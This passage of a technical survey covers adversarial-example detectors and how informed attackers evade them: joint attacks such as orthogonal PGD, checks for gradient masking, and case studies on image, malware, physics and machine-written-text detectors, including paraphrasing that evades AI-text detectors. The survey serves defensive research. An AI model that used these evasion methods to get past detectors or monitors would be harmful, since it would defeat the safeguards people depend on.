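If the classifier gives an attacked image of a cat 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the ideal factor is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the "dog" score to 0.2. If the classifier is right, the ideal factor is 1. The defender trains both networks together on attacked images.

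Pang and colleagues prove that the separation still holds when $A$ has small errors. If $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and the top probability is above $1/(2-\xi)$, then rectified confidence is above one half for right predictions and below it for wrong ones. With $\xi = 0.1$, $A$ must be within 0.05 of its ideal value and the top probability must exceed 0.53.

Pang and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore cannot fool the label and the score together. But the guarantee covers only inputs where the factor is accurate, and an attacker will look for inputs where it isn't. They estimate that learning a factor with $\xi = 0.1$ is about as hard as classifying images into 20 classes, and that keeping that accuracy under attack would be like training a certified classifier for that task. This agrees with Tramèr's view that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

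On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD, rectified confidence slightly raised accuracy on accepted inputs, from 57.3% to 58.2% for ordinary adversarial training and from 57.6% to 58.5% for TRADES. Pang and colleagues then tested five joint attack objectives, each with 500 steps, ten restarts and several weights on the rejection-score term. The strongest attack tried every wrong class in turn and reduced accuracy with an ordinary confidence threshold to 52.2%, compared with 56.7% under the simplest attack. They report that rectified confidence still performed better under all of these attacks.

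They also measured the smallest change needed to beat the system. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took an average L2 distortion of 0.87, while fooling both it and the detector took 3.28. However, they counted an attack as successful only if its score was above the median for the training images. A real system would accept nearly all clean inputs, so its threshold would be lower and an attack would need less distortion.

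Their test with AutoAttack shows how easily a reject option can look better than it is. Rejection raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.3%, but the system mostly had to separate barely successful attacks from untouched images, as in the tests by Sournac and colleagues. Sournac and colleagues also measured how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions for a network trained with Mądry's method. The AUC was 86.8% on clean images and 97.5% under AutoAttack, so mistakes appeared easier to detect under attack.

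Rectified confidence lost its small lead when Chen and colleagues attacked it in 2023. It reached 48.8% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN, compared with 50.0% and 46.1% for adversarial training with an ordinary confidence threshold.

### Making rejection cost something

Besides counting the rejection of slightly altered images as an error, Chen and colleagues consider a charge for rejection that falls gradually as the size $r$ of the change grows:

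$$\text{cost of rejection} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

With $t = 2$, rejecting a clean image has a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer, while rejecting an image altered by half the budget has a loss of 0.25.

Their own defence, the stability check that rejects an input if a short PGD search nearby changes the classifier's answer, is awkward to attack. An informed attacker needs an altered image $z$ that the classifier confidently gets wrong, and the answer must stay the same after the defender's search has moved $z$ to a new point $T(z)$. For each wrong class $j$, Chen and colleagues maximise

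$$\log p_j(z) + \log p_j(T(z))$$

The search has no usable gradient, so the researchers ran it in full to compute $T(z)$ but calculated the gradient as if moving $z$ moved $T(z)$ by the same amount. This is reasonable because the search covers a small radius. On all three data sets, this attack was stronger than one that ignored the search. They also ran AutoAttack and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. To test whether an attacker can force rejections, they ran separate attacks that look for a slightly altered image that the system rejects.

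The table compares all the methods on CIFAR-10. Each uses a threshold that rejects about 5% of the clean images it classifies correctly. In the middle column, rejecting an image altered by up to 15% of the budget (just over one step on the 0–255 scale) also counts as an error.

| System | Error at 8/255, rejecting altered images is free | Error at 8/255, rejecting slight changes counts | Error at 16/255, rejecting altered images is free |
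|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 72.3% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Abstain class | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2% | 51.3% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training, stability check | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, stability check | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

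The attacker could make the confidence-calibrated network misclassify or reject every test image with a tiny perturbation. This follows from the network's training targets, which fall below one half before the perturbation reaches 10% of the budget.

A confidence threshold adds little to adversarial training. Without rejection, the network trained with Mądry's method had 47.6% accuracy at 8/255. The threshold raised this to 50.0%, and the stability check raised it to 56.7%. TRADES began slightly higher, at 48.7%, but also reached only 50.0% with a confidence threshold, so its large lead in the test by Stutz and colleagues probably came mostly from the larger network. The confidence of TRADES may also be less informative. Sournac and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong predictions on clean images with an AUC of 79.9%, compared with 86.8% for Mądry's method.

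The stability check's result is plausible by Tramèr's theorem, because it implies a classifier with about 57% accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that a known classifier had already reached. A stronger attack may still be possible, since this one used an approximate gradient. The check also requires the defender to run ten extra gradient steps on every input, and it can reject too many inputs. On MNIST at the training budget, its total cost with TRADES under the gradual charge with $t = 2$ was 0.130, compared with 0.075 for the confidence threshold, because it rejected many altered digits that the classifier would have got right.

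## How design choices compare across studies

Methods that train a detector against informed attackers share the two-step loop introduced earlier. In the inner step, the defender looks for an altered image $\tilde x$ that raises the classifier's loss and lowers the suspicion score $s_\phi$. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters that training may change. In the outer step, the defender adjusts $\phi$ to lower

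$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_\phi(x), 0) + a\,\ell(s_\phi(\tilde x), 1)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is small when the score is near its target (0 for clean images, 1 for attacked ones) and $a$ sets how much the attacked images count. If $\phi$ includes the classifier's own weights, the defender adds the classification loss.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, follow this form closely. Other studies fill in the parts differently:

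| Study | What the training attack optimises | Classifier | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Weighted sum, with weight 1 on the verifier | Frozen | 7 |
| Lapid and colleagues | One goal at a time | Frozen | 100 |
| Joe and colleagues | Closeness to a wrong class's centre | Trained with the detector | 20 |
| Stutz and colleagues | Confidence in a wrong class | Trained with the detector | 40 |
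| Malinin and Gales | Closeness to a confident wrong output | Trained with the detector | 1 |

The reported results differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Lapid and colleagues raised the average AUC under informed attack from 13% to 98% at an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reached 79% at half that budget. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how strongly each group attacked its own detector.

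### Balancing the two goals of the attack

If $\lambda$ is too small, the training attack produces images that fool the classifier but that the detector already rejects. If $\lambda$ is too large, the images pass the detector but the classifier still labels them correctly. In both cases the detector learns little about images that fool the classifier and also escape detection.

The range of weights that work in an attack objective can be narrow. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a detector that plants a hidden pattern in the classifier and rejects inputs whose inner features resemble it. A weight of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 cut the detector's AUC to 46%. The defence's inventors had tried the same objective without success and reported an AUC of 76% against their strongest informed attacks, even with a budget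 6.3 times as large.

Sometimes no fixed weight λ on the suspicion score works throughout an attack. Suppose an image has two pixels, the classifier's loss rises fastest in the direction (3, 1), and the suspicion score falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A step along the weighted sum, (3 − λ, 1 + λ), advances both goals only if λ is between 1 and 5. If the classifier's gradient later grows tenfold, λ must be between 10 and 50. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the result "perturbation waste", meaning that the attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already reached.

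Their remedy is to drop the weight. While the classifier is still right, the attack works on the classifier, and once the classifier is wrong, it works on the detector. A further refinement removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal:

$$g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert^2}\, g_d$$

where $g_f$ and $g_d$ are the directions that help against the classifier and the detector. In the two-pixel example, the step against the classifier becomes (2, 2), which raises its loss and, for small steps, leaves the suspicion score unchanged. Carlini's version of this attack cut the AUC from 46% to 2%. Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four published detectors with theirs, including a version of the hidden-pattern defence that also ignored a random sample of neurons. That defence's inventors had reported a 2% attack success rate, and the new attack reached 100% at a 5% false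 alarm rate.

*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a cruder form of alternation, in which odd steps attack the classifier and even steps attack the detector. It needs no weight either, but it still takes steps against each model when the image already fools that model.

These comparisons concern attacks on detectors that are already trained, and there is less evidence on training itself. Lapid and colleagues trained with the orthogonal steps, Metzen and colleagues drew the weight at random for each image, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far fixed it at 1. None of them trained the same detector with more than one of these methods. A score based on the classifier's own confidence avoids the problem, because raising the probability of one wrong class serves both goals.

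### Freezing the classifier or training it too

Freezing the classifier preserves its accuracy and lets the defender add a detector to a model already in use. It also means that only the detector changes during training, so the inner attack doesn't have to adapt to a changing classifier as well. Lapid and colleagues conclude that their method has no trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness, because the classifier never changes.

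However, the trade-off moves to the detector. At a 5% false alarm rate, the system rejects one in twenty clean images, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Because the frozen classifier remains easy to fool, the detector has to stop nearly every attack by itself.

Training the classifier along with the detector makes the classifier harder to fool, and it is necessary when the detection score is computed from the classifier's own outputs. However, it may lower accuracy on clean inputs, and classification and detection may compete for the same network's capacity.

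Robust classifiers have done better across studies, at least against the attacks tested so far. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Chen and colleagues' stability check reached 56.7% accuracy with rejection on top of an adversarially trained classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a frozen classifier that was not robust, and their figures imply about 30 to 40%. The networks and attacks also differed, which may explain part of the gap. A direct test would be to freeze an adversarially trained classifier and then train a verifier for it, which would show how much detector-aware training adds when the classifier is already robust.

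Some systems use a single model as both classifier and detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) describes network intrusion detection models that label traffic as normal, attack or adversarial. Training with the third label cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, though the improvement varied between attacks. But the attacks were generated using other models and were not designed to avoid the new label. A similar design by Grosse and colleagues also did well in such tests, but it detected none of the adversarial examples when Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly.

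### When the training attack is too weak

Adversarial training with a weak attack can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to strong attacks but still resists the attack used in training, so accuracy against the training attack doesn't reveal the failure. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term to describe networks trained with a one-step attack whose accuracy under PGD abruptly dropped to zero, even on training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different one-step attack and defines it as overfitting to whatever weak attack the defender trains on.

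Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, and most of the drop took only 75 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose, and accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%. This is gradient masking, and it shows that a test only slightly stronger than the training attack can also overstate robustness.

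Ordinary training doesn't repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. Pan tested the network along a straight line from a running average of its weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. On this account, the training perturbations become weak triggers that reveal the class.

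The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan's method uses it to repair the network. After each pass through the data, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule, and none did with it. Networks trained with the rule reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching the best multi-step training in the comparison in about half the time. In one run, however, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass and reduced the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. In another, the network collapsed on test images while accuracy on the held-out images stayed high.

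All of this work concerns classifiers, but a detector trained on a weak joint attack could fail in the same way, by learning to recognise traces of that attack. One of Yin and colleagues' detectors apparently did this when its training attack took overly large steps. The obvious precaution is to test the detector during training with a much stronger joint attack than the one it trains on.

### A few steps against thousands

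The defender has to attack every training image again in every pass, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their CIFAR-10 verifier on 25,000 images for 20 passes, with seven attack steps per image in each pass, for a total of 140 steps per image. An attacker who runs 1,000 steps from ten starting points spends 10,000 steps on a single image. Using 1,000 steps per image in each training pass would raise the total across all images from 3.5 million steps to 500 million.

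Mądry and colleagues trained their classifier with seven attack steps, which was enough for it to withstand far longer attacks. But fooling a classifier and its detector together is harder. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that it took more iterations and a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone. Lapid and colleagues varied the number of attack steps in training and got the best detector with 100.

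The benefit of running an attack for more steps depends on how the search uses them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compares ordinary PGD with a version that adapts its step size. Over 1,000 iterations, the adaptive version did better than ordinary PGD, which tended to get stuck at mediocre values whatever its step size.

### Testing for gradient masking

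Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a failed attack. The most useful ones for detectors are:

- *Double the number of steps.* If the attack succeeds noticeably more often, it had not finished. Stutz and colleagues' network would have failed this check on SVHN.
- *Raise the budget.* Success must never fall, and should reach 100% once the budget is large enough.
- *Attack without gradients, or from a similar model.* If these attacks succeed on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradients are misleading.
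- *Try random noise.* Ten thousand random changes per image should do worse than a gradient attack.
- *Fix the randomness.* For a score based on dropout, the attack should succeed easily when the defender always switches off the same units. Against the real system, it should average over many draws.
- *Use an attack that played no part in training.* The detector may have adapted to the training attack, even if that attack was once the strongest available.

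Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still pass every check.

The results of Lapid and colleagues fail the budget check. At a 5% false alarm rate, their detectors' reported accuracy under informed attack rose from 99.2% at a budget of about 2.6 to 99.8% at a budget of 8. A thorough attack could not have done worse at the larger budget, which permits every change that the smaller one does. Across their detectors, the attack succeeded up to 17% of the time at some budgets, but at most 6% of the time at 16, the budget used in training.

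The step size may be the cause, since each step was nearly half the full budget of 16. The test used only the orthogonal attack from training and a closely related one. Lapid and colleagues found that the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after training and took this as a sign of robustness, but the loss can also level off this way when the attacker's search is badly tuned.

Tramèr's plausibility bound supports the same conclusion. With 5% false alarms, about 1% of attacks succeeding and a classifier that gets 7% of clean images wrong, the claim is equivalent to at least 87% accuracy with rejection at a budget of 16. Under the bound, this implies a classifier with 87% accuracy at a budget of 8, but the record at that budget is 73.7%. The AUC of 98% is therefore much weaker evidence for detector-aware training than the 79% reported by Vashagh and Razavi-Far.

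A more demanding check plants an adversarial example and sees whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this as follows:

1. Take a clean image and sample some altered versions well inside the budget and others at its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the inner versions from the edge versions.
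3. Run the original attack on the new network. Each edge version is now an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.

When a defense includes a detector, the planted examples must also pass the detector. But if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new task, an attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an altered image that the detector rejects, and a reliable attack passes both tests.

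Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. Failing the test shows that the evaluation can't support the claim of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) is more passive and uses six measurements of the attack's progress to reveal common faults.

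The planted example would need some adapting for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, because the verifier's score is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts, and the test replaces the classifier's classes with two new ones.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Training a detector on attacks in one norm leaves it vulnerable to attacks in another, because each norm's budget allows changes that the other forbids. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its full range, 16 times the usual L-infinity budget. That L-infinity budget allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, more than three times the L2 budget. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, trained only on L-infinity attacks, missed nearly all the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

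Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how well classifiers trained on one type of attack withstand others. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks correctly classified 69.7% of images under L2 attack, 28.4% under L-infinity attack and 2.1% under an attack that slightly warps the image. It classified only 1.2% of images correctly under every attack tested, including one that shifts colours.

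A defender who knows all the attacks in advance can train on them together, for example by using the most damaging one for each image. If new attacks appear later, the defender can instead fine-tune the existing network on them, which Dai and colleagues call continual robust training. However, the network can then lose robustness to earlier attacks. After fine-tuning on the warping attack alone, accuracy under L2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

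To limit this, they penalise how far an attack can move the network's raw outputs $h$:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where $C(x_i)$ is the set of changes the attack may make to image $x_i$. They prove that the difference in average loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances by which each can move the outputs, plus a sampling error. If neither attack can move the outputs far, the network cannot do well under one and badly under the other.

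With the penalty in both stages, accuracy under L2 attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalty also helped against attacks not yet used in training. After training on L2 attacks alone, accuracy under the warping attack was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The warping and colour attacks ran for only 20 steps in testing, so those figures are less reliable than the L2 and L-infinity figures, which come from AutoAttack.

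The table compares ways of preparing a CIFAR-10 network for all four attacks. In the worst case, an image counts as correct only if no attack succeeds on it.

| Training | Clean | Average under attack | Worst case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| Average over all attacks | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
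| Continual, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

After 17 hours of initial training, continual training took about three hours for each new attack. Training from scratch gave better results than continual training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Even the best worst-case figure is about half of what the L2-trained network achieved against L2 attacks alone, so covering more attacks comes with weaker protection against the easier ones.

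Dai and colleagues' penalty keeps the outputs for an attacked image close to those for the clean one. They did not test detectors, and the penalty suits only some of them. It suits a verifier that tries to recover the true label, because such a verifier is also meant to give similar outputs for both images. But it would work against Stutz and colleagues' sliding target and Malinin and Gales's flatter Dirichlet target, which deliberately move the outputs for attacked images.

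### The cost of a training example

Each step of the inner attack needs a forward pass to compute the objective and a backward pass to compute the gradient. If the score is a dropout variance over 30 samples, each step needs 30 of both. A seven-step attack on one training example therefore takes

$$7 \times 30 = 210$$

forward and backward passes, before the defender updates any weights. Ordinary training needs one of each. If ordinary training takes an hour, this training would take almost nine days.

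The defender could draw fewer samples, but then the variance and its gradient become noisy, and the attack may be too weak to train on. Cutting the number of steps may also weaken the attack too much. The randomness that made dropout harder for Carlini and Wagner to evade also increases the compute the defender needs to attack it during training.

Scores that need only one pass, such as entropy, top probability and the mutual information of a Dirichlet network, reduce the 210 passes to seven. A separate verifier roughly doubles that to 14, because each step also goes through the classifier. The same reduction applies after training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system needs one forward pass through each model and takes about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

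Single-pass scores also allow longer attacks. The 100-step attack of Lapid and colleagues takes 200 passes through the two networks, about as many as seven steps take with dropout. Even that required so much computation on larger images that they used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Where to put the threshold

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 40% of attacks, about what Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured on CIFAR-10. For every 10,000 inputs, the system produces

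$$9{,}999 \times 0.05 \approx 500 \text{ false alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 \times 0.40 = 0.4 \text{ attacks caught}$$

Only one alarm in about 1,250 is real, so rejection is worthwhile here only if the benefit of stopping one attack outweighs the harm of about 1,250 false alarms. That may be true if a rejected user just takes another photograph, but it is unlikely to be if a person has to review each alarm.

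Even with a stricter threshold, nearly all alarms are false. At a 1% false alarm rate, the same detector catches 21.5% of attacks, so 10,000 inputs produce an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.2 detected attacks, and one alarm in about 465 is real. For half of all alarms to be real at a 40% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.004%, or one clean input in 25,000. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their CIFAR-10 thresholds with 7,500 clean images, far too few to estimate such a low rate. They also set a separate threshold for each predicted class, which leaves only about 750 images per threshold.

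The calculation also overstates the detector's performance if the attacker is fully informed. Such an attacker can run a copy of the system and submit only images that the copy accepts. If the detector involves no randomness, it will catch none of these attacks, and every alarm will be false. The detector is then useful only when the attacker cannot find an image that passes and so submits nothing.

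## Tests on detectors of generated images, physics data and text

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small photographs sorted into about ten classes. Researchers have also adversarially trained detectors of AI-generated images, malware and machine-written text, but none of these detectors uses an uncertainty score, so they test only the adversarial-training part of the remedy. The attacker's task is also usually simpler, because the detector is the only model in most of these applications and an informed attacker needs to change only its score.

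Adversarial training made a malware detector much harder to evade with the kind of attack used in training, and it halved the success rate of the strongest attack on a text detector. It failed for one type of image detector, although the attack used in training was a poor match for the real one.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors run an image through an image generator and measure how accurately the generator reproduces it. Generators tend to reproduce generated images better than photographs, so a small error suggests a generated image. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such detectors:

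- DIRE turns the image into noise with a diffusion model, reconstructs it, and passes the pixel-by-pixel errors to a trained classifier.
- LaRE2 estimates the error in one step from a compressed version of the image. Its classifier sees both the estimate and the image.
- AEROBLADE compresses and decompresses the image and compares the error with a threshold.

They trained DIRE and LaRE2 separately for four generators, each time on 40,000 photographs and 40,000 generated images. Their informed attack tried to make photographs register as generated and generated images as real. It followed the gradient through the whole reconstruction for 100 steps, at an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all three detectors. Perturbations computed on a different detector, trained for a different generator, still reduced average accuracy to about 50%.

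Jiang and colleagues then adversarially trained DIRE and LaRE2 and attacked them again:

| Generator | DIRE, clean images | DIRE, attacked | LaRE2, clean images | LaRE2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

They describe LaRE2's robustness as modest, which overstates it for three of the four generators. LaRE2 scores above 50% only on FLUX, and a detector that called every image real would score 50% under any attack, because half the test images are photographs.

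Their explanation is that the reconstruction errors are too faint to survive an attack. They measure how much the attack changes the error pattern $\phi$ relative to its original size:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\lVert \phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

The average was about 0.9 for DIRE, so the change was nearly as large as the pattern itself. The average was lower for LaRE2, especially on FLUX, and adversarial training lowered it further.

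This may be right, but the experiment is a poor test of it because the training attacks were weaker than the final attack. Following the gradient through a diffusion model at every training step would have taken too much computation. For DIRE, Jiang and colleagues computed the errors once and perturbed those directly, so the classifier never trained on the errors that an attacked image produces. For LaRE2, they altered the image, but their gradient ignored how each change affected the error estimate. Neither training attack ran for more than eight steps.

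DIRE's score of 0% is a sign of this mismatch. A two-class classifier that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.69, whatever the attacker does. If the attack reverses every answer, the loss on every image is above 0.69. Training that found the true worst case could therefore always have reduced the loss by making the classifier answer 50–50. DIRE's collapse thus provides little evidence about what training against the full attack would achieve.

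Jiang and colleagues also tried to remove the perturbations by adding noise to each image and denoising it with a diffusion model. Accuracy under attack mostly stayed near 50%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to between 51% and 63%, because denoising also removed the errors that the detectors measure.

AEROBLADE has no trained classifier for adversarial training to adjust. A defender could retrain the autoencoder, the network that compresses and decompresses the image, but detection works best when the defender uses the same autoencoder as the generator. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two newer detectors of this type, HFI and RDD, using 300 generated images and 100 real ones. Twenty attack steps were enough to reduce the AUC to 50% or less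 at a budget of 3 or 4, about half the usual budget.

Using three autoencoders and taking the lowest error did not stop the attack, even when the attacker had targeted only one of them. Light JPEG compression or blurring helped slightly, but heavier processing hurt detection more than it hurt the attack.

An extra score in RDD, which measures how well a diffusion model can denoise the compressed image, was more promising. On 100 generated images, it performed close to chance when the perturbation was small and improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. It helped a lot against one version of the attack and much less against the other. But neither version was designed to control this score, so an informed attacker would probably do better. Demchenko and colleagues leave developing effective defences to future work.

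### An added detector in particle physics

Physicists often train classifiers on simulated particle collisions and then apply them to real ones. No one is attacking these classifiers, but the simulation may differ from reality in ways that nobody has noticed. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) use adversarial examples to estimate how much damage such differences could do.

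The CONSERVAttack method alters simulated events until the classifier assigns them to a different class. It keeps the distribution of each measured quantity, and the correlations between quantities, nearly unchanged across the whole data set, so the altered data should pass the checks that physicists usually run. It does not limit how much a single event can change.

The fooling ratio is the share of events whose predicted class changes. On simulated Higgs boson data, with 30 quantities per event, attacks that used the classifier's own gradients had an average fooling ratio of 0.89. To test defences, Bechtle and colleagues trained ten classifiers of the same design from different random starts, and tested each mostly on events altered to fool the others. Without a defence, the fooling ratio was about 0.7. Retraining the classifier on altered events reduced it to about 0.2, or 0.15 if they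 picked the best round of retraining for each classifier. A separate detector, trained to distinguish altered events from clean ones, reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08. If the ratio without the detector was again about 0.7, the detector caught roughly nine in ten of the events that fooled the classifier.

However, nobody optimised an attack against the detector. CONSERVAttack follows the classifier's gradient and has no term for evading a detector, so this was an oblivious attack. The detector was also trained on events from the same procedure that produced the test events. Grosse and colleagues' detector also looked strong under these conditions, but failed completely once Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly. The retrained classifiers have a similar problem, because the new training events in every round came from attacks on the initial classifier, not the retrained one. Bechtle and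 colleagues had started with attacks that used each classifier's own gradients, but found it very hard to build networks that withstood them.

Bechtle and colleagues want an upper bound on the error that unknown flaws in a simulation could cause. For that they need the worst case, which only a joint attack would search for. An oblivious attack may still be a fair model of a flawed simulation, since the flaws are not designed to evade detection.

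### Malware

The best evidence that adversarial training carries over comes from AdvDA, a malware detector that converts a program file into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Malware changes quickly, so the defender retrains the detector every month on a fixed set of older programs and 500 recent ones.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) trained AdvDA on PGD attacks computed against its current parameters. They then attacked the trained detector with full access to it and four times as many steps as in training. Without adversarial training, every attack succeeded. When they trained with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, only 2 to 5% of attacks of that size succeeded against their best two versions.

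The protection did not extend far beyond the training budget. When the attacker used a budget of 8, the best detector trained at a budget of 2 missed 70% of attacks, at a false alarm rate of 2%. Training at 8 reduced the share of missed attacks to 9%, but the detector then caught 10 to 16 percentage points less of the unaltered malware. Attacking more of the training data also improved protection. At the smaller budget, the average attack success rate was 28.6% when only the 500 recent programs were attacked during training, and 3.2% when the older programs were attacked as well.

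These rates may be too low, because the test attack ran for only 20 steps. PGD also alters the image of a program, and the altered image may not correspond to a working program. Li, Akil and Bertino therefore ran a second attack, MalGuise, which edits the program itself without changing what it does and uses only the detector's score. It evaded the original AdvDA 13% of the time and versions trained on its results 3 to 5% of the time. But MalGuise evaded a different malware detector more than 90% of the time, so an attack better suited to AdvDA might evade it more often.

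Detectors trained on MalGuise failed against PGD every time, and training on PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. A defender would therefore have to train on both attacks, but nobody has tested that combination on AdvDA.

### Machine-written text

Gradient attacks are harder to apply to text because an attacker cannot change a word by a small fraction. Most studies instead let the attacker query the detector and see its output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained a text detector together with an attacker that makes small wording changes, updating both at every step. Before training, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of machine-written texts. When they ran the attack again on the trained detector, it succeeded on 46.1% and needed about 191 queries per text instead of 63.

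Their headline figure of 5.5% is an average over all the attacks they tried, most of which were not designed to evade the detector, so 46.1% is the more useful number.

The results also show that an attack with full access to a model can still be weak. One white-box attack, which used the detector's gradients, succeeded on only 45.5% of texts before adversarial training, less than half as often as the attack that used only the detector's outputs. After training, the white-box attack succeeded on 5.1%, so someone who tested only with it would have concluded that the detector was nearly secure.

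In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) adapted adversarial training to cases with very few labelled texts. Four attacks succeeded against their detector 10.0% of the time on average, but none was optimised against the trained detector. They also retrained two earlier adversarially trained detectors, including the one from *Iron Sharpens Iron*, on a small number of texts. Both performed close to chance when a language model rewrote the texts to sound more human. As with images, the benefit of adversarial training seems to depend heavily on the amount of data.

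In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) also weakened RADAR, one of those two detectors, by using its own scores to guide the rewriting of text. Its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 12.4% to 3.1%, though its AUC fell only from 76.7% to 72.3%. They also tested Fast-DetectGPT, which has had no adversarial training but is closer to an uncertainty score because it relies on the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a text. Its detection rate fell from 32.3% to about 1%.

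### False alarms and common measures

These tests use more realistic data than CIFAR-10, and some give a better idea of the consequences of false alarms. Li, Akil and Bertino report results at false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which are typical for malware detectors. For the least robust version of their detector, lowering the allowed rate from 2% to 0.5% raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 40%. Bechtle and colleagues ran a detector on real collisions recorded at CERN in 2012, although it had been trained only on simulations. It accepted about the same share of clean events in the real data as in the simulations. At strict settings that share was about 80%, so the detector would discard about one clean event in five.

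False alarms on text can be far more common than a detector's threshold was set to allow. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applies the same alterations to human and machine-written texts, and tests nine detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Some alterations made a detector flag up to 98% of the human texts. People paraphrase and mistype their own writing, so a threshold set on clean text may be badly wrong in use. Adversarial training could make this worse if the detector learns to treat any alteration as a sign of machine writing. Duan and colleagues, for example, label human texts as machine-written once a language model has rewritten them. That label is defensible, but a detector trained with it may also flag people who use a language model to polish their own work.

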